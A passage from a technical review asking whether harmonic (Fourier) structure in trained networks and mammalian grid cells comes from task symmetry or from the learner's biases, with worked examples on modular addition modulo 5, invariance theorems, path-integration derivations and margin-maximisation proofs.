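# Task symmetry or learner bias: why networks and brains represent symmetry groups with harmonics

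## Symmetry groups, harmonics and the possible causes of harmonic structure

A harmonic is a wave pattern that belongs to a particular symmetry. The sines and cosines that repeat a whole number of times around a circle are the harmonics of rotation, and plane waves, which look like evenly spaced ripples, are the harmonics of movement across a flat surface. Fourier analysis breaks a signal into such waves. The same waves also appear inside systems that learn, although nobody put them there. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) lists several cases: artificial neural networks that learn arithmetic on a cyclic number system, networks that learn to give the same output when a signal shifts cyclically, networks that learn to navigate, and the grid cells of the mammalian brain. In each case, the waves match a symmetry of the problem.

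The match has several possible explanations. A simple one is that the problem has a symmetry, so anything that solves the problem must contain the harmonics of that symmetry. This may be wrong or only partly right. The network's architecture, training objective, optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its weights), limited number of neurons or training data statistics could also make waves more likely than other solutions. Telling these explanations apart takes some vocabulary from group theory, and the numbers 0 to 4 are enough to illustrate all of it.

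### Groups, representations and harmonics

A group is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. Composing two elements always gives an element of the group, and how a composition is bracketed doesn't affect the result. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The cyclic group of order 5, written C₅, has the elements 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its composition is addition modulo 5, which means adding two elements and keeping the remainder after dividing by 5. The inverse of 3 is 2, because 3 + 2 leaves remainder 0. The elements of C₅ also correspond to the rotations of a regular pentagon, where g is a turn of 72g degrees.

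A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that composing elements multiplies the matrices: ρ(g + h) = ρ(g)ρ(h). It differs from a learned representation, which is the pattern of internal activity with which a network or a brain encodes an input. One representation of C₅ uses 5 × 5 matrices that shift a list of five numbers around by g places. A change of coordinates splits these matrices into smaller blocks, and a block that cannot be split further is an irreducible representation, or irrep. Over the real numbers, C₅ has three irreps: the trivial one, which assigns the number 1 to every element; a rotation of the plane by 72g degrees (frequency 1); and a rotation of the plane by 144g degrees (frequency 2). Frequencies 3 and 4 add no new irreps because they are frequencies 2 and 1 run backwards. For any prime p, frequencies k and p − k are equivalent in the same way,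 which leaves (p − 1)/2 frequencies besides the trivial one (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026, *Symmetry without a manifold*). In non-commutative groups, where the order of composition matters, as it does for the rotations and reflections of a triangle, some irreps remain matrices larger than 1 × 1 even over the complex numbers, and the entries of those matrices replace sines and cosines.

A harmonic, or Fourier feature, is a function on the group built from one irrep. For C₅ the harmonics are cos(72°·kg) and sin(72°·kg). The Fourier transform measures how much of each a function x contains, by computing

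x̂(k) = x(0) + x(1)e^(−2πik/5) + x(2)e^(−4πik/5) + x(3)e^(−6πik/5) + x(4)e^(−8πik/5)

for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Five numbers go in, five come out, and one can recover the first five from the second. Every function on C₅ is therefore a sum of a constant and the sines and cosines of frequencies 1 and 2.

A function is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same, and equivariant if its output changes in a matching way. Addition modulo 5 is equivariant when a increases by 1, because the sum also increases by 1. It is also invariant when a increases by 1 and b decreases by 1, because the sum stays the same.

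### Modular addition, worked in two ways

Modular addition is the task of computing (a + b) mod p, which is the same as composing two elements of the cyclic group of order p. It is a standard small test case for studying what networks compute internally. Researchers usually choose a prime p, such as 31 or 113, and encode each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. The network returns a score for each of the p possible answers, and the highest score determines its answer. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, define the margin as the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest score among the wrong ones. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin, so margins are comparable only when the size of the weights is fixed. Networks are trained on part of the p² pairs and tested on the rest. They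 often fit all their training pairs long before they answer the held-out ones correctly, a delay that researchers call grokking. After grokking, the network represents each number as an angle at a few frequencies and adds the angles, according to Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) in *Grokking Can Be Steered*.

A network can add modulo 5 by implementing a lookup table with 25 hidden neurons, one for each pair of inputs (i, j). The neuron for (i, j) adds entry i of the first one-hot vector to entry j of the second, subtracts 1, and outputs 0 unless the result is positive, so it is active only for its own pair. A single connection leads from each neuron to the correct answer, such as from the neuron for (3, 4) to the output for 2. The network gets all 25 sums right.

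The other way uses angles. At 72 degrees for each unit, 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288 degrees. Their sum is 504 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144 degrees, or two units, so the answer is 2. A network can add angles this way because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, so products of waves in a and waves in b give waves in a + b. It can then score each candidate answer c by cos(72°·(a + b − c)). The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.31, and 0 and 4 get −0.81. Frequency 2 works equally well. At 144 degrees for each unit, 3 is at 72 degrees and 4 is at 216, and their sum, 288, is the angle for 2.

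Both networks are correct on every pair, so a network can answer correctly without using harmonics. A table needs every cell filled in, but once complete it computes the same function as the angle method. High accuracy on held-out pairs therefore shows that training has found the right function, but not how the hidden neurons compute it.

### Grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal stands at any point of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. Edvard Moser, May-Britt Moser and their students discovered grid cells in rats in 2005. The cells keep working in complete darkness, according to the review *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, and brain imaging has found similar signals in humans. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen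 and colleagues, 2022) describes how grid cells are organised into modules that jointly encode the animal's position. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in how far they are shifted.

*Hexagons all the way down* adopts a common idealisation in which a grid cell's firing is the sum of three plane waves whose directions lie 60 degrees apart. Plane waves are the harmonics of the group of movements across a plane, so a grid cell uses harmonics to represent position on the floor, much as a cosine-shaped neuron uses them to represent elements of C₅.

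Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the evidence that grid cells serve path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Removing one type of glutamate receptor from the region, for instance, disrupted grid cells, spared other spatially tuned cells and impaired path integration. Yet path integration also has its lookup-like solution. In a place code each neuron fires at one spot, and a step north hands the activity to the cell one step further north. This is simple, but it needs a cell for every position. A place code is in effect the one-hot code of navigation, and the question about grid cells has the same form as the question about modular addition: other codes would do, so why this one? (Whether networks trained to navigate help to answer it is a matter of dispute.)

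### Why the question is easy to pose badly

Finding Fourier components in a network is not yet a finding about the network, because every function on a group has a Fourier expansion. The one-hot code for 0 in C₅ is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and its five Fourier coefficients are all equal to 1. As a sum of waves it reads

(1 + 2cos(72°·g) + 2cos(144°·g)) / 5,

which is 1 at g = 0 and exactly 0 at the other four elements. The lookup table, then, contains every frequency from the start. Kam and colleagues make the same point geometrically. A code that uses all frequencies equally puts the p elements at the corners of a regular simplex, the many-dimensional relative of the tetrahedron, with a cosine similarity of −1/(p − 1) between any two. For p = 5 that is −1/4. One-hot vectors have this arrangement too, once one subtracts their mean. The two methods for 3 + 4 even meet here: add the scores from frequency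 1 to those from frequency 2, and the correct answer gets 2 while each wrong answer gets −0.5, which is a one-hot answer on a different scale.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's "Fourier fraction", the share of hidden activity that depends only on the sum a + b, cannot distinguish a lookup code from a sparse harmonic one. They note that Fourier waves and plain indicators of the form "the sum is c" both span the relevant space of functions. A layer of five neurons, one for each possible sum, would therefore have a Fourier fraction of 1 without any wave-shaped responses. Conversely, a network of pure single-frequency neurons can have a fraction of only 2/5, because squaring its inputs also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. The measure still serves their purpose of tracking how features that suit the task build up.

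A test for whether a code "respects the group" can be just as empty. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, require that each movement Δ have a matrix T(Δ) that updates the neural activity correctly from every starting point: g(x + Δ) = T(Δ)g(x). With five neurons and five elements, almost any code passes, because for any five linearly independent activity patterns there is a matrix that sends each one to the next. With two neurons, the requirement does constrain the code. Unless all five elements have the same pattern, they must lie at the corners of a regular pentagon or a stretched version of one, in the order of frequency 1 or frequency 2. A continuous variable such as direction has more values than any population has neurons, so the requirement always constrains its code. Dorrell and colleagues show that N neurons can then carry only mixtures of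 a constant and the sines and cosines of fewer than N/2 frequencies.

### Five levels of detail

Only structure beyond this minimum needs explaining. It occurs at five levels, and an explanation that works at one level may fail at the next.

1. The code respects the group at all. The same movement changes the activity in the same way from every starting point, and it does so where this is not automatic: with fewer neurons than elements, or with distances between activity patterns preserved. One-hot codes and evenly spaced place codes pass this test as well as waves do.

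2. The code uses few frequencies, or each neuron uses only one. A neuron that responds to a single element of C₅ has half of its energy in each frequency, apart from the constant; a cosine-shaped neuron has all of it in one. (With p = 3 there is only one frequency to have, so 5 is the smallest prime for which the question arises.) In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), the trained two-layer networks had one frequency and its mirror image in every neuron. The count for a neuron and the count for the population can differ, since a network of single-frequency neurons may still use every frequency between them.

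3. The code uses these frequencies and no others. Doubling every number modulo 5 turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 into 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 and keeps all sums correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). It also turns frequency 1 into frequency 2. The task thus offers no reason to use one of them over the other, and the same argument covers all the nontrivial frequencies of any prime p. If a network uses only frequency 1, the reason lies elsewhere. For grid cells the matching question concerns the spacing and orientation of the lattices.

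4. Single neurons have a particular tuning shape, such as a hexagonal lattice. A population can carry frequency 1 with one cosine neuron and one sine neuron, or with five neurons that each have a smooth bump of the form 1 + cos(72°·(g − s)) around a different element s. In two dimensions, Dorrell and colleagues found that random codes of the kind they allow give irregular blotches. Hexagons appeared once they also demanded non-negative firing rates, limited activity and a clear separation of the positions that matter.

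5. A particular circuit produces and uses the code. Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 with a hidden layer of 256 neurons. Under standard training about 154 neurons effectively took part in the computation. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, the number rose to about 254. The networks used the same Fourier method in both cases, and test accuracy went from 99.8% to 97.6%.

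### Candidate causes

The first possible cause of harmonic structure is task symmetry, a group of transformations that preserve the correct input-output rule. For example, if a + b = c, the equation still holds after shifting a and c by the same amount.

Data symmetry is a group of transformations that preserve the statistics or the encoding of the training data, whatever the task. It can differ from task symmetry. Addition modulo 5 remains the same rule if some pairs are missing from the training set, or if the numbers are encoded in a way that favours one frequency. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied the second case. They replaced the one-hot vector with other vectors and analysed two-layer networks that start from vanishingly small weights. These networks learn one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on each irrep's dimension and its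 strength in the encoding, so changing the encoding can change the order even when the task stays the same.

The other four candidate causes belong to the learner. Together they make up its inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

Architecture includes the arrangement of the layers and the operation each neuron applies to its input. Some operations nearly supply the trigonometry. If a neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the sum, the result contains a wave in a + b without further learning.

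Training objectives usually include regularisation, such as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. In networks with exactly this squaring operation, Kam and colleagues report that regularisation, rather than the architecture, imposes the single-frequency form on the neurons. This matters for interpreting many experiments, because weight decay is so common in them that it is easy to overlook as a possible cause.

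The optimiser and the initial weights determine which of many possible end points training reaches. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a single neuron trained without weight decay can fail to settle on one frequency. From some starting weights, which random initialisation produces with positive probability, the neuron shuts down with its energy spread equally over all frequencies. From others, it stays active and memorises one cell of the addition table. One neuron cannot solve modular addition, so the proof does not show what a full network needs for the task. It does show that gradient training alone does not push every neuron towards a single wave.

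The last possible cause is limited resources, namely the number of neurons, the energy they can use and the range of their firing rates. Dorrell and Whittington calculated that place cells were the best code under every objective they tried, with or without path integration, as long as neurons outnumbered positions. Grid cells became optimal only when neurons were scarce and the code also had to support path integration. Scarcity has a similar but weaker effect in arithmetic. A table for the sum of two numbers modulo 5 has 25 entries, while a table for the sum of ten numbers has almost ten million. Marchetti and colleagues, in the same 2026 paper, conclude that any solution that scales well to long sums must represent the structure of the group. That seems right, but a network could do this without waves, by using the two-number table nine times in a row.

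These causes overlap in practice. The constraint that neurons cannot output negative values is part of the architecture in a network and a biological limit in a brain. Dorrell and Whittington warn that a pattern in a trained network may come from many different choices in architecture, training or regularisation, and that testing them all is often hard.

### Forced and selected structure

Structure is forced if every solution of the task has it, and selected if some solutions lack it but the learner reaches one that has it. In modular addition, the network with 25 table neurons solves the task without single-frequency neurons, so these neurons are selected rather than forced when they appear.

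Networks that produce the same output can have very different hidden activity. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the best solutions of a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. Inserting any invertible matrix Q after the first step and its inverse before the second changes the hidden activity but not the output. This leaves so much freedom that they could pick a solution whose hidden activity traces the outline of an elephant. They did something similar in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, without changing its answers on the training images.

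They also found that this freedom disappears among the linear solutions with the smallest total weights, where the similarities between hidden patterns are unique and reflect the task and the data. Robustness to noise in the weights has a comparable effect, but robustness to noise in the inputs and low error on new data do not. So the hidden layer can mirror the task because of a learner bias toward small weights. In this model, that bias fixes the geometry of the population but not the shape of single-neuron tuning, because the hidden patterns can still rotate as a whole, which changes the tuning of every neuron.

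Whether a structure is forced therefore always depends on which solutions one considers. Structure that is optional among all solutions may be unavoidable among those with small weights, few neurons or non-negative activity. When a theorem assumes such a condition, one still has to ask whether the condition comes from the task or from the learner.

Different kinds of evidence can identify different causes. Only a proof that covers all solutions can establish that the task forces the structure, and a single counterexample can refute that claim. Proofs about training can show which property of the learner selects the structure, but only for the simplified learners they cover. Experiments that keep the task and change the learner can show that the learner selected the structure, if it disappears under a different optimiser or without weight decay. If the structure survives, the evidence is weaker,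 because all the learners tested may share the bias that matters. Changing the training target while keeping the learner tests whether the structure depends on the task itself or on the particular output chosen for training.

A search for the optimal code involves no training and finds the code that scores best under stated goals and limits. It can separate the effect of scarce neurons from accidents of optimisation, but other evidence is needed to show that a brain or a network is optimised for those goals. Comparing networks with built-in equivariance to ordinary ones shows how much of the structure a network can learn without that constraint. Studies of data statistics can reveal harmonics that were already present in the encoding or the co-occurrences before any task was imposed. Recordings from brains can establish which levels of structure exist in an animal, and interventions can link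 them to behaviour, but researchers cannot rerun evolution with a different learner. Agreement between independently trained networks is compatible with both explanations, because a shared task and a shared bias would each produce it.

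## Proofs that symmetry produces harmonics

*Harmonics of Learning*, by Marchetti and colleagues, comes closest to proving that a task forces artificial networks to use harmonics. It proves that if a network of a certain kind gives the same output whenever a group transforms its input, its weights are harmonics of that group. A separate argument for grid cells starts from path integration and derives sums of sinusoids. Both arguments assume that a finished network or brain has certain properties and derive what its weights or activity must look like, without considering training. How much they explain therefore depends on where those properties come from.

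### The invariance theorem

Suppose a network receives a signal on C₅, which is a list of five numbers x(0), …, x(4), and must give the same output when the list shifts cyclically. Each unit in the first layer has five weights and computes the weighted sum w(0)x(0) + … + w(4)x(4). The weights are complex numbers, so one unit does the work of two real neurons. The theorem's conclusion is that each unit's weights form a single harmonic, w(g) = w(0)e^(2πikg/5), for some frequency k. It rests on four assumptions:

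- Invariance: the output is the same for a signal and for all its shifted versions, whatever the signal.
- The adjunction property: shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the opposite way. This holds whenever the input enters the network only through weighted sums.
- Unitary symmetries: if two settings of the weights give the same input-output function, and each unit's weights have the same overall size in both, then the settings differ only by a unitary matrix for each unit. For a commutative group this matrix is just a phase, a complex number of absolute value 1. The function thus almost determines the weights.
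- Surjectivity: the weighted sums of a unit can take every value in the space available to it. For C₅ this only means that the weights are not all zero.

The proof for C₅ starts by shifting a unit's weights by one place. Because of invariance and the adjunction property, the network still computes the same function, and the shift does not change the size of the weights. The shifted weights must therefore equal the old ones times a phase c, so w(g + 1) = c·w(g) for every g. Five shifts return the weights to where they started, so c⁵ = 1. This means c = e^(2πik/5) for some integer k, and the weights are a wave of frequency k.

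For a non-commutative group, the weights are matrices, and a unitary matrix ρ(g) replaces the phase. Shifting by h and then by g is the same as shifting by gh, so ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), which makes ρ a representation. Surjectivity ensures that ρ(g) is unique. It also ensures that ρ is irreducible, because a smaller representation inside it would confine the unit's sums to part of their space.

If the weights are also orthonormal up to a common scale, no two units can share an irrep, and there are exactly enough units for every irrep to appear once. The first layer then computes the full Fourier transform, up to a factor of fixed size for each unit. For C₅, this means one unit for each of the frequencies 0 to 4. Networks that learn modular addition usually end up using only a few frequencies, so this part of the theorem does not describe them.

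### Networks that escape the theorem

The theorem relies mainly on the assumption that the symmetries are unitary. Marchetti and colleagues prove that this assumption holds for spectral networks, whose simplest units output the squared absolute value of a weighted sum. It also holds for a single neuron if its activation function takes a value at zero that it takes nowhere else nearby. A standard ReLU acting on a real sum does not meet this condition, because it outputs zero for every negative input. For deep networks, the result covers only the first layer, whose units must be orthonormal. Near the zero signal, the later layers must also combine these units with coefficients that are non-zero and all different.

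Almost any random choice of coefficients meets the last condition, but there are important exceptions, such as the function |x(0)|² + … + |x(4)|². It is invariant because a cyclic shift only reorders its terms. A network can compute it with five units that each output one entry of the signal, by squaring the outputs and adding them with equal coefficients. The weights of these units are one-hot vectors, which are orthonormal but are not harmonics. By Parseval's theorem, the function also equals (|x̂(0)|² + … + |x̂(4)|²)/5, so a network can also compute it with a pure harmonic in every unit.

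In the harmonic solution, a shift changes only the phase of each unit's sum, and the squaring discards the phase. In the one-hot solution, a shift makes the units trade places, so that each does what its neighbour did before. The theorem yields harmonics because it excludes such trades, but they are common. A convolutional network that applies one filter at every position, wrapping around at the edges, and adds the results with equal weight is invariant to cyclic shifts for any filter shape. The lookup table for modular addition works similarly, since changing (a, b) to (a + 1, b − 1) moves the activity to another neuron connected to the same answer.

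Complex weights also matter. A single real neuron can only use the phases 1 and −1. Of these, only c = 1 satisfies c⁵ = 1, so all five weights must be equal and the neuron cannot detect any wave. Two real neurons, one with cosine weights and one with sine weights, can together detect a wave in an invariant way if the network adds the squares of their outputs. A complex unit has this pair built in. Marchetti and colleagues name real weights as a direction for future work.

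The theorem also does not necessarily apply to networks that perform modular addition. The proofs for single neurons and deep networks rely on how the network responds to signals close to zero. Modular addition specifies answers only for p² pairs of one-hot vectors, so a network can do the task perfectly without having the invariance that the theorem needs.

### Recovering a group from its weights

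The Fourier transform of a group contains its whole multiplication table, which can be read off the weights. For C₅ with orthonormal units, each element g has a list of five weights, one from each unit: 1, e^(2πig/5), e^(4πig/5), e^(6πig/5) and e^(8πig/5). Multiplying the lists for 3 and 4 entry by entry gives the list for 2, because 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. To find the product of two elements in an unknown group, one multiplies their lists and picks the element whose list is closest to the result. With exact weights for C₅, the distance is 0 for the right element and √10, about 3.2, for each of the others.

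This leaves room for error, which Marchetti and colleagues quantify in an approximate version of the theorem. If the weights are exactly orthonormal, the method still gives the right table as long as the shifted weights of every unit lie within √(1/2)/(√n + 1) of a unitary transformation of the originals, where n is the number of group elements. For a commutative group with 6 elements, this bound is about 0.205, or 8% of the length of a unit's weight vector. With 113 elements, it is 0.6% of that length. The bound shrinks as the weights depart from orthonormality. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may tolerate larger errors in practice.

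They tested it on three groups: C₆, the product C₂ × C₂ × C₂, and the six rotations and reflections of a triangle. Each training example paired a random signal with a transformed copy, without labeling the transformation. The trained networks yielded the correct table for all three groups. The researchers then added noise to the copies and trained 20 networks at each noise level. Most runs still recovered the table with a noise standard deviation of up to about 0.5, but beyond a critical level the success rate fell sharply to zero.

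However, the training objective directly rewarded invariance and orthonormality, and the architecture already contained the number and sizes of the group's irreps. C₆ and the triangle group both have six elements, but C₆ has six complex irreps of size 1, while the triangle group has two of size 1 and one of size 2, so the two networks differed before training. The experiment shows that gradient training can satisfy the theorem's assumptions well enough to reveal the group, but it does not test whether harmonics would appear in a network without those assumptions.

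### From movement updates to sinusoids

Path integration calls for equivariance rather than invariance, because the code has to change when the animal moves. The argument starts from the linear update rule of Dorrell and colleagues, in which a matrix W(d) turns the N firing rates g(x) at position x into those at x + d:

g(x + d) = W(d)g(x) for all x.

According to Dorrell and Whittington, John Issa and Kechen Zhang were the first to study models of this type, in 2012. *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2020) and work by Dorrell and colleagues later connected these models to Fourier analysis. The derivation is easiest to follow on a line.

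1. Movements compose. Moving by d and then by e turns g(x) into W(e)W(d)g(x), while moving by d + e in one go turns it into W(d + e)g(x). Both must equal g(x + d + e). On all the activity patterns that occur, W(d + e) is thus the same as W(e)W(d), which makes W a representation of the group of movements.

2. Small steps determine large ones. If the code varies smoothly, a tiny step δ has a matrix close to I + δB, where I is the identity matrix and B is a fixed matrix, the generator. Dividing a movement d into n equal steps gives (I + (d/n)B)ⁿ, which approaches the matrix exponential exp(dB) as n grows.

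3. The exponential splits into simple parts. Along an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue α + iω, moving by d multiplies the activity by e^(αd)(cos ωd + i sin ωd). If B has too few eigenvectors to span the space, terms such as d·cos ωd appear as well.

4. Firing rates are bounded. If α is not zero, activity grows without limit in one direction, and terms such as d·cos ωd grow too. Only constants and pure sinusoids remain.

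5. Every position follows from one. Since g(x) = W(x)g(0), the activity of each neuron is a sum of a constant, sines and cosines. Each frequency takes up two of the N dimensions, one for the sine and one for the cosine, which explains the limit of fewer than N/2 frequencies.

Movement on a plane has two generators, one for east and one for north. They commute, because going east and then north leads to the same place as going north and then east. They therefore share eigenvectors, and the sinusoids become plane waves. *Exponential Map Models as an Interpretable Framework for Generating Neural Spatial Representations* starts from the generators instead, and shows that if they commute, the code for a location does not depend on the animal's route there.

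The fourth step works only if activity is bounded. A code with three neurons whose activities are x, y and the constant 1 obeys the linear rule but contains no waves. Dorrell and colleagues exclude such codes by replacing the infinite plane with a very large torus, a surface on which every straight path along one of its two axes returns to its start. They argue that this loses nothing of interest, because such codes cannot keep firing rates bounded and non-negative.

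That is true on an infinite plane, but in a room one metre wide x and y are bounded, and they are never negative if measured from a corner. The derivation therefore holds only if the code works far beyond the room. The same issue came up in their simulations, where they had to apply the firing-rate limits over a wider area than the simulated animal visited. Otherwise the optimiser found what they call "trick solutions", which behaved properly only in a small region.

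### Does path integration require a linear update?

The way movements combine is the same on any open floor and for any animal, so it is part of the task, but the matrix is not. Dorrell and colleagues say they use a matrix "for mathematical convenience", and that attractor networks, the leading circuit models of grid cells, seem to follow a different update equation. Dorrell and Whittington add that a separate weight matrix for each movement is not very plausible biologically, although movement signals that gate a circuit's connections could ease the problem.

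Gao and colleagues begin with a general update g(x + d) = F(g(x), d), in which F can be any function. The task requires only that updating by d and then by e have the same effect as updating by d + e. Any code that gives each position a distinct pattern can meet this requirement, because F can find the position for the current pattern, add the movement and produce the pattern for the new position.

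A single neuron can path-integrate on C₅ with an irregular code, such as firing rates of 3, 9, 1, 7 and 5 for the elements 0 to 4. To add 1, a circuit replaces 3 with 9, 9 with 1, and so on, until 5 leads back to 3. Under the linear rule, adding 1 must multiply the rate by a fixed real number, and five multiplications must restore the original rate. That number can only be 1, so the neuron would have to fire at the same rate for every element. Linearity therefore excludes the irregular code, which path integration alone allows.

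Dorrell and Whittington discuss the irregular code, in which each neuron fires at several unrelated places. Such neurons can support path integration, but the circuit has to learn how each combination of active cells changes with each movement, and this knowledge is useless for any other arrangement of firing fields. This may well be a good reason for a brain to avoid the code, but it counts as an inductive bias because it concerns learning and wiring.

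Neurons' responses need not look like waves, even when the code satisfies the linear rule. A ring of five place cells satisfies the rule with permutation matrices, which only reorder the activities, and like any one-hot code it contains every frequency. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about attractor networks in which a bump of activity moves across a sheet of cells with joined edges. The circuit that moves the bump is nonlinear, but the movement permutes the cells' activities, so the code still satisfies the linear rule.

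Permutations only handle whole steps, and one might hope that continuous movement excludes place cells. It does exclude fields with sharp edges, because these contain infinitely many frequencies. Smooth fields remain possible. Suppose that five neurons encode an angle θ and that each has the tuning curve

((1 + cos(θ − s))/2)² = 3/8 + (1/2)cos(θ − s) + (1/8)cos(2(θ − s)),

with the preferred angles s spaced 72 degrees apart. The curve contains only a constant and frequencies 1 and 2, which is within the limit for five neurons, and a suitable matrix exists for every rotation. Each neuron fires at its maximum at its preferred angle, at 43% of that rate 72 degrees away, and at less than 1% of it 144 degrees away. The code is smooth, bounded, non-negative and exactly linear in its updates. An experimenter who recorded one of these neurons would nevertheless see a single bump.

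### The Principle of Isomorphism

A weaker conclusion can still hold without linearity. In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a task's structure constrains the topology of the population activity, meaning its overall shape regardless of stretching and bending. For a module of grid cells, they derive a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface.

One derivation uses path integration. The order of movements does not matter, so the transformations of the code form a commutative group. These transformations also vary smoothly and connect to each other without gaps. If the group is also compact, which roughly means that it is closed and does not extend to infinity, a classification theorem implies that it is a torus. Gao and colleagues had already made this argument for general, nonlinear updates.

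The alternative derivation uses distances. The floor an animal moves on is flat, so the code should have a flat geometry too. For a closed surface, the Gauss–Bonnet theorem equates the total curvature with 2π times the Euler characteristic, which depends only on topology. A flat surface has zero total curvature, so its Euler characteristic must be 0, and the only closed surfaces that satisfy this are the torus and the Klein bottle. The Klein bottle has no consistent left and right, so the torus is the only option left. Xu and colleagues present the two derivations as alternative routes to the same result and do not claim that the brain pursues two separate goals.

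Both routes depend on compactness, which is justified by the limits on firing rates, but those limits do not guarantee it. A neuron can represent every position x on an infinite line by arctan(x), which stays between −π/2 and π/2. Each position has its own value v, and updating v to arctan(tan(v) + d) integrates a movement d exactly. The activity is bounded, but the code still has the shape of a line rather than a ring. Positions far from the origin on the same side have almost identical values, so a little noise makes them indistinguishable. Excluding this code requires assuming good resolution everywhere, in addition to path integration.

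The result also assumes that the space has no edges. A sheet of place cells that covers a room can integrate movements within it, and its activity has the topology of the floor, including the edges. Xu and colleagues say that their result applies to a code for space that is effectively boundaryless, not to the enclosure used in an experiment. The torus therefore follows only if the animal's real task is to navigate without a fixed boundary, which is an empirical assumption, though a plausible one for a rat in the wild.

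The authors also stress that topology does not determine the firing patterns of single cells. They illustrate this with a network that maps each position to a point on a torus, and then to the activity of 32 non-negative neurons. Its objective rewarded matching the distances between activity patterns to the distances between nearby positions, and set a target size for the torus. Hexagonal patterns appeared reliably only at intermediate sizes. Patterns were diffuse on small tori and tended towards squares on large ones, although the topology was the same throughout.

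### How far the proofs reach

Sorting the assumptions by origin leaves relatively few on the side of the task.

| Assumption | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Movements compose, and their order does not matter | Task |
| The output is invariant | Task, if it specifies the output for all signals; otherwise also the learner |
| The function determines each unit's weights up to a unitary matrix | Learner: architecture |
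| The weights are orthonormal | Learner: objective or a built-in constraint |
| A matrix updates the code | Learner: architecture |
| Activity is bounded | Learner: physical limits |
| The code is compact and has no edges | Partly the task (unbounded space), partly the learner (limited activity and resolution) |

The path-integration arguments assume, rather than prove, that the code respects the group. The linear rule is an explicit form of this assumption, and the Principle of Isomorphism presupposes that updates compose in the same way as movements.

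The proofs establish more about the number of frequencies. The invariance theorem shows that each unit has exactly one frequency, as long as units cannot trade places. The linear rule limits the number of frequencies in the whole population, but any neuron can still mix them, and the limit excludes nothing if there are as many neurons as positions.

None of the arguments implies a preference for particular frequencies. A single unit can satisfy the invariance theorem with any frequency k, and orthonormal units must together use every frequency. The linear rule permits plane waves of any spacing and orientation.

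Why single grid cells have hexagonal tuning also remains an open question. Gao and colleagues add a condition of isotropic scaling, meaning that a small step of a given length changes the activity by the same amount in every direction. They prove that mixtures of three plane waves, 120 degrees apart and equal in wavelength, satisfy both this condition and the linear rule, but leave the converse to future work. The two conditions are not enough to guarantee hexagonal tuning, because two perpendicular waves of equal wavelength also satisfy them and produce a square lattice.

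These proofs depend on the circuit only through their assumptions, such as weighted sums in the first layer or a matrix for each movement. A brain or network with different wiring that meets the same assumptions would have the same harmonics.

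## Proofs about which solution training selects

A lookup table and a set of waves can both add modulo p without error, so a proof that training leads to waves has to use something besides the task. Some proofs rank all the correct networks by a quantity that training tends to increase, and identify the highest-ranked ones. Others follow the weights through training from a random start. All apply to small networks with simple activation functions, but they show fairly precisely which properties of the learner favour harmonics.

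### Harmonics give the largest margin

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) study a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron has three lists of p weights: u for the first number, v for the second and w for the possible answers. For the pair (a, b), it adds (u(a) + v(b))²·w(c) to the score of answer c. The network's margin is the correct answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer, across all p² pairs.

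Morwani and colleagues compare margins at a fixed weight size, which they measure with the L₂,₃ norm. This norm is calculated by cubing the ordinary length of each neuron's vector of 3p weights, adding the cubes and taking the cube root of the total. The exponent 3 matches how a neuron's contribution to the scores grows with its length. Doubling the length multiplies both the contribution and the neuron's term in the sum by eight, so dividing the same contribution among many short neurons instead of a few long ones doesn't change the norm.

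They prove that in every network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin, the u, v and w of each active neuron are cosine waves of the same frequency and size, and the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 also occurs in at least one neuron of such a network. For p = 5, 16 neurons are enough, eight for each frequency.

A 2019 theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues links margins to training. It concerns networks that minimise cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, plus a small penalty on the size of the weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of these networks approaches the largest possible.

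The proof has to show that no other network does better, and it does so by comparing the worst case with the average. The smallest lead can never exceed the average lead over all pairs and all wrong answers. The average is easier to handle because each neuron contributes to it separately. A single neuron's contribution is

2/((p − 1)p²) · [û(1)v̂(1)ŵ(−1) + û(2)v̂(2)ŵ(−2) + … + û(p − 1)v̂(p − 1)ŵ(−(p − 1))],

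where the hats denote Fourier coefficients. Products of different frequencies cancel in the average over all pairs.

Each remaining term multiplies three amplitudes, while the budget limits the sum of their squares, so splitting a neuron between frequencies lowers the total. Suppose half of a neuron's squared length moves from frequency 1 to frequency 2. Each amplitude is then 0.71 of the original value, each product of three is 0.35 of the original product, and the two products add up to 0.71 of it. The neurons that are best for the average lead therefore each have a single frequency.

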